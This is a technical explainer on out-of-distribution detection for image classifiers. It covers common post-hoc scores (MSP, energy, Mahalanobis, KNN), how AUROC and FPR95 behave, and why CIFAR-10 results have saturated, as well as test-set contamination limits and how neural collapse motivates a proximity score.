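# Why out-of-distribution detection scores saturate on easy benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, and what further gains require

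## How out-of-distribution detectors work and how they are scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes in a classifier's training data. It is needed because image classifiers assign every input to one of their training classes. For example, CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes (airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks). A classifier trained on it gives one of those ten labels to a photograph of an apple, often with high confidence. An OOD detector adds a second output that flags the apple as unfamiliar. Images from the same source and the same classes as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and the detector should not flag them.

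An image is OOD if its class is not one the classifier was trained to recognize, regardless of how the image looks. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a standard benchmark for the field, that a blurry dog is still ID for a CIFAR-10 classifier. They call a change of class a semantic shift and a change of appearance a covariate shift. In practice, detectors respond to both, which is one reason some test sets are far easier than others.

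A post-hoc detector computes its score from a trained classifier without changing the classifier's weights. It is easy to try because it needs no retraining, doesn't reduce accuracy on the original task, and usually runs on several architectures with the same code. Other methods change the training itself or add outlier images to it. CIFAR-10 has long been a routine small test for post-hoc detectors, but progress on it has been slow. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, many newer detectors score no higher on CIFAR-10 than a simple baseline from 2016, though even the best fall well short of a perfect score.

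### From pixels to a decision

A CIFAR-10 image enters the network as 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. The network's layers turn these into a feature vector $h$, the activations in the last layer before the output layer. Papers often call these activations "penultimate features". In ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, $h$ has 512 entries.

The output layer holds one weight vector $w_c$ and one bias $b_c$ for each class $c$. It computes a raw score, or logit, for every class:

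$$f_c(x) = w_c^\top h + b_c$$

For CIFAR-10 that gives ten logits. The softmax function then turns them into ten positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest $p_c$. The detector computes a single number $S(x)$ from values somewhere along this path and compares it with a threshold $\tau$. If $S(x) \ge \tau$, the detector labels the image ID; otherwise, it labels the image OOD.

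The threshold $\tau$ can be chosen without OOD data. It is usually set so that 95% of ID images pass. Nearly all the research effort goes into $S$.

### Four scores

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, sort post-hoc detectors by how much of the network they use. Some use only the output layer, some use the features together with the class labels of the training data, some combine the features and the output layer, and some store training features. Four older scores cover most of that range, and later detectors tend to be variations on them.

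The oldest is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \, p_c(x)$$

A classifier's top probability is a poor measure of confidence on its own. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%. But detection only requires that unfamiliar images tend to get a lower top probability than familiar ones, so that some threshold will separate many of them.

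The energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, goes back one step and uses the logits before softmax has normalised them:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_c e^{f_c(x)}$$

This score is the negative of what physicists would call the energy, so a higher score means a more familiar input. The full formula has a temperature constant, set to 1 here. The largest logit dominates the sum, so the score is roughly the value of that logit, slightly smoothed.

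A small case shows what softmax throws away. Suppose a three-class network gives one image the logits 10, 5 and 1, and another image the logits 6, 1 and −3. The gaps between the logits are identical, so both images get exactly the same softmax probabilities, with a maximum of 0.993. Their energy scores are 10.007 and 6.007. In general

$$\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c f_c(x) - S_{\text{energy}}(x),$$

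so MSP compares the top logit with the total and loses the overall level of the logits. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two real images and a CIFAR-10 classifier. A CIFAR-10 image and a picture of a house number got top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, next to energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. One hand-picked pair cannot establish that energy is the better detector in general, though it does show the mechanism.

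The Mahalanobis score skips the output layer and works on the features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, average the training features of each class to get a class mean $\mu_c$, and pool the spread around those means into one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean, with the covariance setting the scale:

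$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \; -(h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

The $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes a deviation count for more in directions where ID features vary little. A deviation of three units from the mean adds 1 to the squared distance along a direction with a standard deviation of 3, but 36 along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.5.

The formula assumes that each class's features form a Gaussian cloud of the same shape. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that such clouds would imply class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. The assumption is therefore compatible with a softmax classifier, but it may still be false. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested the features of each class for normality in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, and the test rejected it. With thousands of images per class, such a test can detect small departures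 from normality, so we can't infer much from the rejection about how much less effective the distance is in practice.

Sun and colleagues' own score, KNN (for k-th nearest neighbour), drops the assumption. It scales every feature vector to length one, $z = h / \lVert h \rVert$, stores the scaled vectors of the training set, and measures how far a new image lies from its $k$-th closest stored vector $z_{(k)}$:

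$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

They use $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 200$ for CIFAR-100. Using the 50th neighbour instead of the first prevents a single stray training image from making an odd input look in-distribution. The squared distance between two vectors of length one is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so KNN depends only on the direction of the features. Energy also depends on their length, because a longer feature vector in the same direction usually gives a higher top logit. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (Liu and Qin, 2023) builds a detector on this difference.

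| Score | Part of the network it uses | What it needs from the training set |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | Softmax output | Nothing |
| Energy | Logits | Nothing |
| Mahalanobis | Features | Class means and a shared covariance |
| KNN | Features, scaled to length one | The stored feature vector of every training image |

The Mahalanobis score needs much less storage than KNN. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it requires ten means and a 512 × 512 matrix, under 270,000 numbers, while KNN keeps 50,000 vectors of 512 entries, or 25.6 million numbers. Lee and colleagues also describe a version of the Mahalanobis score that adds up distances from several earlier layers, with weights fitted on validation samples. Benchmarks list that version as MDSEns and the last-layer version as MDS.

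### AUROC and FPR95 on ten images

To test a detector, researchers score a set of ID test images and a set of OOD images and see how well the two groups come apart. Say a detector gives these scores:

- ID images: 9, 8, 7, 6, 3
- OOD images: 5, 4, 2, 1, 0

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, with ties counting half. Chance is 50% and perfect separation is 100%. For example, five ID and five OOD images make 25 pairs. Suppose the ID images at 9, 8, 7 and 6 score higher than all five OOD images, which accounts for 20 pairs, and the ID image at 3 scores higher than only the OOD images at 2, 1 and 0. The ID image then scores higher in 23 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 92%.

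The name comes from a second way to compute the same number, as the area under a curve. The curve plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the threshold falls from the highest score. In the example, it rises to 80% of ID images before any OOD image is accepted, stays level while the OOD images scoring 5 and 4 are accepted, and reaches 100% of ID images at a threshold of 3. The area under it is $0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 1 = 0.92$.

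FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, uses a single threshold. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) describes it as the probability that an OOD image passes as ID when the detector accepts 95% of ID images. Lower is better. With five ID images, accepting four gives a true positive rate of only 80%, so the threshold must drop to 3 to accept all five. Two of the five OOD images, with scores of 5 and 4, also pass, so FPR95 is 40%.

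The same ten scores therefore look good by one metric and bad by the other because of one ID image. Had it scored 5.5 instead of 3, AUROC would be 100% and FPR95 zero. If instead the top OOD image had scored 8.5 rather than 5, a much worse error by the detector, AUROC would fall to 80%, but FPR95 would stay at 40% because that image was already above the threshold. In a real test with 9,000 ID images, the 450 lowest-scoring ones determine the threshold, so FPR95 depends heavily on the low tail of the ID scores, while AUROC depends on all the pairs of ID and OOD images.

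FPR@95 depends on which class is treated as positive. Liang and colleagues treat ID images as positive, and so does the first version of the OpenOOD benchmark, which Yang, Wang and colleagues describe in *OpenOOD*. Version 1.5 treats OOD images as positive, so its FPR@95 is the share of ID images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD images. On the ten scores above, catching all five OOD images means flagging every score of 5 or below, which includes one of the five ID images. This gives an FPR@95 of 20%, compared with 40% under the other convention. AUROC is the same under both conventions, because swapping the classes and reversing the scores does not change any pairwise comparison.

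### Training sets and test sets

Most of the classifiers are trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-1K. Krizhevsky's page for CIFAR-10 lists 60,000 colour images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size but 100 classes, so each class has a tenth as many examples. Both are labelled subsets of the 80 Million Tiny Images collection. ImageNet-1K has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, at far higher resolution. Zhang and colleagues also use a 200-class subset, ImageNet-200, for experiments that need less compute.

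For OOD images, researchers use other datasets whose classes do not overlap with the training classes. How closely those datasets resemble the training data matters a lot, so the field divides them into near-OOD and far-OOD. Yang and colleagues define near-OOD datasets as having only a semantic shift, while far-OOD datasets also have an obvious change in appearance. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 is very near because its images come from the same collection and also show single objects, but from different classes. Handwritten digits are far because they differ from photographs of frogs and trucks in both meaning and simple pixel statistics.

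For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues grouped the OOD sets by how well existing detectors did on them, because with 1,000 varied classes it was hard to judge by meaning what counts as near. The two harder sets, SSB-hard (49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories) and the hand-curated NINCO (5,879 images), became near-OOD. The far-OOD sets are iNaturalist (plant and animal photographs), Textures, and OpenImage-O (general photographs). Near-OOD is therefore harder than far-OOD on ImageNet partly because the sets were grouped by difficulty.

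### Two suites for CIFAR-10

Papers that report CIFAR-10 results use one of two main collections of OOD test sets. The older one developed between 2017 and 2022, partly from sets that Liang and colleagues made by cropping or shrinking larger photographs to 32 × 32 pixels. The newer one comes from OpenOOD.

| OOD test set | What it shows | Older suite | OpenOOD v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Objects in 100 other classes | No | Near-OOD |
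| TinyImageNet | Objects in 200 classes, minus overlaps | No | Near-OOD |
| SVHN | House numbers from street-view photographs | Yes | Far-OOD |
| Textures | Surface patterns | Yes | Far-OOD |
| Places365 | Scenes | Yes | Far-OOD |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | No | Far-OOD |
| LSUN | Ten kinds of scene, cropped or resized | Yes | No |
| iSUN | Scenes, resized | Yes | No |

Both suites are in current use. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results on the six OpenOOD sets for its CIFAR-10 classifier, while *DAVIS* (2026), another post-hoc method, reports results on the older sets for CIFAR-100. The older suite also varies from paper to paper. Sun and colleagues average over five sets, using only the cropped version of LSUN, and Liu and colleagues add the resized version as a sixth. Zhang and colleagues leave out the resized version because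 its images contain obvious artefacts that make detection trivial.

Average scores from the two suites cannot be compared because the older suite's average includes no near-OOD sets. Sun and colleagues did test CIFAR-100, but reported it in a separate table of hard cases. A detector with an AUROC of 96% on every far-OOD set and 88% on every near-OOD set would average 96% on the older suite and 93.3% over the six OpenOOD sets. Papers also average OpenOOD results differently. Zhang and colleagues report near-OOD and far-OOD separately, while *Exploiting Local Flatness* pools all six sets.

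Scores on the three test sets that both suites share are still not safe to compare, because the networks and the images differ too. Liu and colleagues use a WideResNet, while OpenOOD uses a ResNet-18, retrained three times. OpenOOD also removes 1,305 images from Places365 because they overlap in meaning with the training classes. It tunes each detector's constants on held-out validation images from TinyImageNet, in categories that the test images do not include, whereas Liang and colleagues tuned theirs separately for each OOD test set, using 1,000 images from that set. OpenOOD's own test sets differ between versions, since the first release has FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, where version 1.5 has SVHN. A difference between two detectors' scores is meaningful only when the same people ran both on the same classifier and the same test images, or when both runs followed one protocol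 closely enough to be equivalent.

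## How high CIFAR-10 scores are, and how high they could go

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when its scores have reached either a ceiling or a plateau. Scores at a ceiling are close to the highest value that the metric or the test data allows, while scores on a plateau have stopped rising well below that value. CIFAR-10 has both, depending on the comparison dataset. The best detectors separate its images from house numbers almost perfectly, so scores on that test can barely rise. Against CIFAR-100, the best post-hoc detectors have stayed near 90% AUROC since 2022.

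### The ceiling on far-OOD sets

The older suite contains only far-OOD sets, and its scores are the ones close to 100%. Cheng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Early High-Frequency Injection for Geometry-Sensitive OOD Detection*, compare fourteen methods on it, all with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. These are the AUROC values for six of them:

| Method | Changes the training | SVHN | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | Places365 | Average |
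|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | No | 91.25 | 92.73 | 92.12 | 88.50 | 88.64 | 90.65 |
| Energy | No | 91.22 | 96.14 | 95.59 | 89.37 | 91.02 | 92.67 |
| KNN+ | Yes | 99.61 | 98.01 | 96.21 | 97.43 | 94.88 | 97.23 |
| PALM | Yes | 99.91 | 99.65 | 95.17 | 98.29 | 94.80 | 97.57 |
| DPL | Yes | 99.71 | 99.47 | 97.84 | 98.81 | 96.39 | 98.45 |
| EIHF (Cheng and colleagues) | Yes | 99.75 | 98.54 | 97.14 | 97.54 | 96.89 | 97.97 |

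(The selection leaves out ReAct, ASH and ViM, because their rows contain apparent misprints. ViM's values on three of the five sets, for instance, are identical to those of another detector, ODIN.)

PALM scores 99.91% on SVHN, which means it orders nine pairs in 10,000 wrongly. On Places365, no method in the comparison scores above 96.89%, and PALM, the best method on SVHN, scores below 95%. An average of 98% on this suite therefore combines some sets where scores are nearly perfect with one where the best score could still rise by about three points.

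All the scores near 100% come from methods that change how the network is trained or, for EIHF, its input. Post-hoc detectors, which work on an ordinary classifier, are still several points below 100% on CIFAR-10, even on easy test sets. Energy averages 92.67%, and the best post-hoc average that Zhang and colleagues report on OpenOOD's far-OOD sets is 93.48%.

Detectors built on CLIP, a large model trained to match images with their captions, have reached perfect scores. With the CIFAR-10 classes as ID, both *TINS* (2026) and *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) report an AUROC of 100% and an FPR95 of zero on handwritten digits. A better detector could not score higher on that test. But the same detectors score only 92.34% and 91.81% on CIFAR-100.

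### The plateau on near-OOD sets

Post-hoc scores have stopped rising on the near-OOD part of OpenOOD, which consists of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, MSP averages 88.03% over the two sets. Only four of the other nineteen post-hoc detectors do better, and the best of them, KNN, gets 90.64%.

Four years after KNN, *Exploiting Local Flatness* introduced a new post-hoc score called FOLD and tested it on the same suite:

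| Post-hoc detector | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP (2016) | 87.19 | 88.87 | 88.03 |
| Energy (2020) | 86.36 | 88.80 | 87.58 |
| KNN (2022) | 89.73 | 91.56 | 90.64 |
| FOLD (2026) | 89.45 | 91.83 | 90.64 |

FOLD scores 0.27 points higher than KNN on TinyImageNet and 0.28 lower on CIFAR-100, so their near-OOD averages are the same to two decimal places. FOLD raises the average over all six OpenOOD sets from KNN's 92.19% to 92.46%, but the gain comes from the far-OOD sets, mainly Places365.

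Post-hoc detectors plateau near 90.6%, but other methods score well above that on the same images. Zhang and colleagues report 92.68% for the best method that changes the training without using any outlier images. Outlier exposure (OE), which also trains the network on images known to be OOD, reaches 94.82%. *AOE* (2026), a refinement of OE, reports 95.64%. Part of the gain from outlier images may depend on how closely they resemble the test images, so one should not expect 95.64% on arbitrary unfamiliar objects. Still, the result shows that the metric and the two test sets allow scores at least five points above the plateau. The limit on post-hoc detectors must therefore come from the features of an ordinarily trained classifier or from the ways people have found to score them.

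### What a point of AUROC is worth

Comparing gains at 90% with gains at 99% requires a unit other than the AUROC point. Take a simple model in which the ID scores and the OOD scores both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $\mu_{\text{ID}}$ and $\mu_{\text{OOD}}$. The separation is the distance between the means in standard deviations:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{ID}} - \mu_{\text{OOD}}}{\sigma}$$

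Draw one ID score and one OOD score at random and subtract the second from the first. The difference is also normal, with mean $d'\sigma$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, since the variances of independent draws add up. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, the share of a standard normal population that lies below a given value.

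FPR95 follows from the same picture. The threshold that accepts 95% of ID images lies 1.645 standard deviations below the ID mean, and therefore $d' - 1.645$ standard deviations above the OOD mean. The share of OOD images beyond it is

$$\text{FPR95} = \Phi(1.645 - d')$$

The table shows what happens when a detector improves by the same amount, half a standard deviation, from different starting points.

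| $d'$ | AUROC | AUROC after adding 0.5 to $d'$ | FPR95 | FPR95 after adding 0.5 to $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 63.8% | 95.0% | 87.4% |
| 1.81 | 90% | 94.9% | 43.3% | 25.2% |
| 2.33 | 95% | 97.7% | 24.8% | 11.9% |
| 3.29 | 99% | 99.6% | 5.0% | 1.6% |

The same improvement raises AUROC by almost 14 points from chance level, 5 points from 90% and 0.6 points from 99%, so gains near the top are small partly because of the scale. An AUROC of 99% is also further from perfect than it sounds, since a detector at that level still accepts one OOD image in twenty.

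In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, MSP scores 90.65% and DPL scores 98.45%. On this scale, $d'$ rises from 1.87 to 3.05, a gain of about 1.2, though the conversion is only approximate because each score is an average over five test sets. Raising the score one more point, to 99.45%, would require increasing $d'$ by another 0.55, nearly half the gain from the previous 7.8 points.

FPR95 changes fastest when $d'$ is close to 1.645, where AUROC is about 88%. Around there, adding 0.1 to $d'$ lowers FPR95 by about 4 points but raises AUROC by only 1.4 points. Near-OOD scores on CIFAR-10 are in this range, so a real improvement on the plateau should be easier to see in FPR95, as far as the model holds.

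It holds better for AUROC than for FPR95. *Exploiting Local Flatness* gives Cohen's d, a standard estimate of the same quantity as $d'$, for three versions of its score on ImageNet-200. The formula converts these values of 0.520, 1.605 and 1.689 into AUROCs of 64.3%, 87.2% and 88.4%, close to the reported averages of 62.2%, 87.8% and 88.7%. This is a loose check, because the reported figures average five OOD sets and the scores behind Cohen's d may come from a different mix.

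Estimating FPR95 from AUROC can produce large errors. KNN's AUROC of 89.73% on CIFAR-100 implies an FPR95 of 44%, but the measured value is 38%. Energy's 86.36% implies 54%, but the measured value is 67%. The two detectors are 3.4 points apart in AUROC and 29 points apart in FPR95. Energy evidently gives a minority of CIFAR-10 images very low scores, which lowers the threshold and lets in many OOD images. It is safest to use $d'$ to compare the sizes of AUROC gains and to measure FPR95 directly.

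In 2022 Yang and colleagues wrote in the first OpenOOD paper that some benchmarks, which they didn't name, had passed 99%, and that a move from 99.2% to 99.4% no longer counted as valuable. That move removes a quarter of the wrongly ordered pairs. Under the normal model, it also adds 0.15 to $d'$, as much as a move from 90% to 91.7%. The improvement in the detector could therefore be respectable, but a difference of 0.2 points may be no larger than the sampling error or the effect of errors in the test set.

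### ID images in the OOD test set

Suppose a share $e$ of the images in an OOD set really show one of the training classes. An ideal detector scores every genuine OOD image below every ID image. It has no reason to score the stray ID images differently from other ID images, so a comparison between the two is a coin toss. The highest AUROC it can reach is

$$(1 - e) \cdot 1 + e \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \frac{e}{2}$$

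The same detector accepts 95% of the stray ID images in the OOD test set, as it does with any ID images, so its FPR95 cannot fall below $0.95e$. Contamination of only 0.4% ($e = 0.004$) lowers AUROC by 0.2 points, as much as the difference between 99.2% and 99.4%.

Actual contamination is often much higher. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) audited the OOD sets for CIFAR-10. It first identified whole classes that match a CIFAR-10 class, such as the six dog breeds in TinyImageNet, and then looked for individual images that show a CIFAR-10 object under an unrelated label. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) did a similar audit for ImageNet-1K, inspecting 400 random images from each OOD set and setting aside the unclear ones. The two limits in this table follow from the counts in these two papers.

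| ID classes | OOD set | Images showing ID classes | Highest AUROC | Lowest FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.02% | 99.99% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 3.6% | 98.2% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 12.1% | 94.0% | 11.5% |
| ImageNet-1K | OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 97.6% | 4.7% |
| ImageNet-1K | Textures | 25.6% | 87.2% | 24.3% |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard | 41.6% | 79.2% | 39.5% |
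| ImageNet-1K | Places | 59.5% | 70.3% | 56.5% |

Some of the overlap is in the class names, such as *hayfield* in Places and *hay* in ImageNet. Other overlap is accidental, such as the many images of zebras in the *striped* class of Textures.

Some detectors have nevertheless beaten these limits. Yang and colleagues' 2021 paper lists three with AUROCs of 99.5% to 99.9% for CIFAR-10 against the uncleaned TinyImageNet, where the limit is 94.0%, and FPR95 values of 1.56% or less, where the limit is 11.5%. These limits apply to detectors that respond only to what an image shows. To beat them, a detector must score a Chihuahua from TinyImageNet lower than the dogs in CIFAR-10, which it can do only by picking up differences between the two collections. For ImageNet, *Exploiting Local Flatness* lists an AUROC of 97.97% for the detector ViM on Textures, where the limit is 87.2%. That score is also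 above the 90% limit that would apply to a version of Textures without its four most obviously overlapping classes, in which Bitterwolf and colleagues still found 20% of images to be ID.

When Yang and colleagues moved the 1,207 stray TinyImageNet images to the ID side, the three AUROCs fell to between 88.8% and 90.4%, and FPR95 rose to between 51% and 69%. After the move, 10.8% of the ID images come from TinyImageNet. A detector that ranked every CIFAR-10 image above every TinyImageNet image, and put the TinyImageNet images in random order, would then have an AUROC of $0.892 + 0.108/2$, or 94.6%, and an FPR95 of about 54%. The measured FPR95 values are roughly in line with this, but the AUROCs are four to six points lower, so something other than the relabelling must also have changed. The image files are a likely candidate, since an older resized version of TinyImageNet has obvious artefacts,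 like the resized LSUN.

Contamination also shrinks the differences between detectors. If a detector has an AUROC of $A$ on the genuine OOD images, its measured AUROC is $(1-e)A + e/2$, so a true gain of one point appears as $1-e$ points. That is 0.88 points on the uncleaned TinyImageNet and about 0.4 on the ImageNet version of Places. The distortion can be worse in practice, because a stronger model recognises more of the stray objects and each counts as a mistake. In an example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a vision transformer is penalised for correctly finding a pole beside an empty desert road, while a weaker ResNet-50 is rewarded for missing it. When they removed such images from Species, a set of animal, plant and fungus photographs, the false positive rate fell by 25.6% for MSP and by 33.2% for the Mahalanobis score.

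Overlapping images probably don't explain the plateau on CIFAR-10, since OpenOOD leaves out the ones that the 2021 audit found. CIFAR-100 is less certain, because Yang and colleagues counted all of it as OOD since its classes are disjoint from those of CIFAR-10. But for overlap to limit scores to 90%, one CIFAR-100 image in five would have to show a CIFAR-10 object, and the 92.34% that *TINS* reports would then be hard to explain. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses a stricter selection, keeping only 50 of the 100 classes and dropping those related to CIFAR-10 classes, such as bear and fox. But a fox isn't a dog, so dropping it makes the test easier without correcting an error.

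The opposite error, an OOD image in the ID test set, has the same effect. If a share $g$ of the ID images show none of the training classes, the limit becomes $1 - (e+g)/2$. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, looked for such images in the ImageNet-1K validation set. They started from 2,597 images that an earlier relabelling project had assigned to none of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators judged each image separately, and a third joined them when they disagreed. The annotators confirmed 655 images as OOD, found an ImageNet class in 962, and could not settle the other 980. The confirmed images make up 1.3% of the 50,000 validation images and lower the limit to 99.3%. They currently reduce detectors' scores very little, because detectors accept most of them as ID. Even the best combination of a supervised classifier and a post-hoc detector in the study accepts 64.4%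 of them.

### Misclassified images in the ID test set

The classifier's own mistakes set another limit, though only for some detectors. The ResNet-18 classifiers of Zhang and colleagues get 95.06% of CIFAR-10 test images right. If the other 4.94% receive the same scores as OOD images, each comparison between one of them and an OOD image is a coin toss, and AUROC cannot exceed

$$1 - \frac{0.0494}{2} = 97.5\%$$

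This applies mainly to MSP. A network splits the probability between two classes for a cat that looks rather like a dog, and may do the same for a fox, so both images get a low maximum probability. Yang and colleagues describe MSP as based on the observation that networks give lower probabilities to both misclassified and OOD inputs. Scores based on the logits, such as energy, have the same problem to the extent that the top logit drops for ambiguous images.

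The limit doesn't necessarily apply to distance scores. If the network places the cat's features close to the mean of the dog class, the Mahalanobis score is high even though the label is wrong. The KNN score is also high if many dog images are nearby. Cheng and colleagues' method, which uses Mahalanobis distance, averages 97.97% on the older suite. The limit also doesn't apply to detectors that use a separate model such as CLIP. Even for MSP, 97.5% is approximate, because networks misclassify some images with high confidence. Those images score higher than most OOD images, which raises the limit.

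A one-point difference in classifier accuracy can greatly change the lowest attainable FPR95. If the classifier misclassifies 4.94% of the ID images, a threshold that accepts 95% of them can reject every misclassified one, so FPR95 could in principle be zero even though AUROC cannot exceed 97.5%. At 94% accuracy, the threshold would have to accept one in six misclassified images, and with them one in six OOD images, so FPR95 could not fall below 17%.

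Label errors in CIFAR-10 make the limit slightly less strict. A cat labeled *dog* is still an ID image, so the mistake doesn't contaminate the OOD test. But if the classifier correctly answers *cat*, usually with a high score, that answer is counted as an error. If such cases made up half a point of the 4.94%, the limit would rise from 97.5% to 97.8%. The actual figure is uncertain. In *When VLMs Meet Image Classification*, Pang, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared the original labels with labels chosen by a vote of several models and label-cleaning tools, and estimated a label accuracy of 0.975 for CIFAR-10 and 0.856 for CIFAR-100. They used only the first 100 images of each test set, which is too few to measure an error rate of a few percent precisely. The CIFAR-100 figure also partly reflects images with more than one valid label, such as a forest scene with a man and a boy.

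The plateau is well below all of these limits. MSP's near-OOD average of 88.03% is 12 points short of a perfect score, and the classifier's mistakes can account for only about 2.5 of those points. Most of the gap must come from CIFAR-10 images that the classifier labels correctly but scores no higher than an unfamiliar object.

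## How separated classes make unfamiliar images detectable

Late in training, a classifier's features approach a pattern called neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. The features of each class draw together towards a single point, and these points spread out evenly. Many post-hoc OOD scores measure how closely an image's features fit one of the training classes, so if the classes are tight and well spaced, an image that fits none of them should stand out.

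### The four properties of neural collapse

Let $C$ be the number of classes, $\mu_c$ the mean training feature of class $c$, and $\mu_G$ the mean of all training features. The within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ is the average of $(h - \mu_c)(h - \mu_c)^\top$ over all training images, and it describes how far features scatter around their own class mean. (It is the matrix that the Mahalanobis score inverts.) The between-class covariance $\Sigma_B$ is the average of $(\mu_c - \mu_G)(\mu_c - \mu_G)^\top$ over the classes, and it describes how far apart the class means lie. Liu and Qin write the four properties, NC1 to NC4, as limits:

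1. NC1: each class shrinks to its mean, so $\Sigma_W \to 0$.
2. NC2: the centred class means $\mu_c - \mu_G$ become equally long, and the cosine between any two of them approaches $-\frac{1}{C-1}$.
3. NC3: each class's weight vector comes to point the same way as its centred mean, so $\frac{w_c}{\lVert w_c \rVert} - \frac{\mu_c - \mu_G}{\lVert \mu_c - \mu_G \rVert} \to 0$.
4. NC4: the classifier comes to pick the class with the nearest mean, so $\arg\max_c \,(w_c^\top h + b_c) \to \arg\min_c \lVert h - \mu_c \rVert$.

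The value $-\frac{1}{C-1}$ follows from the centring. Scale the centred means to length one and call them $p_1, \dots, p_C$. They add up to zero, and every pair has the same cosine, so

$$0 = p_1^\top (p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_C) = 1 + (C-1)\cos\theta.$$

*Maximum Class Separation as Inductive Bias in One Matrix* (Kasarla, Burghouts and colleagues, 2022) gives a recipe for separating class vectors that adds one class at a time. Two classes start at 1 and −1 on a line. To add a third, the recipe places it at (1, 0), multiplies the old pair by $\sqrt{1 - 1/4} = 0.866$, and moves the pair to the other side of the origin, at (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866). The three vectors now lie in a plane, 120° apart, with a cosine of −0.5 between each pair. Adding a fourth class the same way gives the corners of a tetrahedron in three dimensions. Ten classes need nine dimensions and are 96.4° apart, and a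 hundred classes are 90.6° apart.

This geometry requires subtracting $\mu_G$. The last-layer features of a ResNet are averages of non-negative activations, so two raw feature vectors can never be more than 90° apart.

### From collapsed features to a score

Liu and Qin prove that NC1 and NC3 together determine where the training features go. For a training image with predicted class $c$,

$$h - \mu_G \to \lambda w_c, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\lVert \mu_c - \mu_G \rVert}{\lVert w_c \rVert}.$$

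The proof starts from NC1, under which $\Sigma_W$ goes to zero. The diagonal entries of $\Sigma_W$ sum to the average squared distance between a training feature and its class mean. Since squared distances cannot be negative, every training feature converges to its class mean. Subtracting $\mu_G$ from the feature and dividing by $\lVert \mu_c - \mu_G \rVert$ therefore gives a rescaled feature that converges to the unit vector along the centred class mean. By NC3, the gap between that unit vector and $w_c / \lVert w_c \rVert$ also goes to zero. By the triangle inequality, so does the gap between the rescaled feature and $w_c / \lVert w_c \rVert$.

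The theorem covers only training images, in a limit that ordinary training does not reach. Liu and Qin hypothesize that features of ID test images lie close to the weight vector of their predicted class, and that features of OOD images lie further away.

To turn this into a score, they need a measure of closeness. Euclidean distance would require an estimate of $\lambda$, which is unreliable before training has converged, so they use the angle and multiply it by the length of the weight vector:

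$$\text{pScore}(x) = \cos(w_c,\, h - \mu_G)\,\lVert w_c \rVert = \frac{w_c^\top (h - \mu_G)}{\lVert h - \mu_G \rVert}$$

The second form shows that the top logit, $w_c^\top h + b_c$, equals $\lVert h - \mu_G \rVert \cdot \text{pScore}(x)$ plus a constant for the class. The proximity score is therefore the top logit minus that constant, divided by the length of the centred feature, whereas the energy score still depends on that length.

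Under complete collapse, the factor $\lVert w_c \rVert$ would be the same for every class and have no effect, but in real networks it varies. Liu and Qin argue that classes with longer weight vectors have larger decision regions and looser clusters, so a wider angle should be acceptable for them. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, most of the proximity score's gain over the Euclidean version comes from ignoring distance. The AUROC averaged over five OOD sets is 75.2% for the Euclidean version, 83.3% for the cosine alone and 84.4% for the proximity score.

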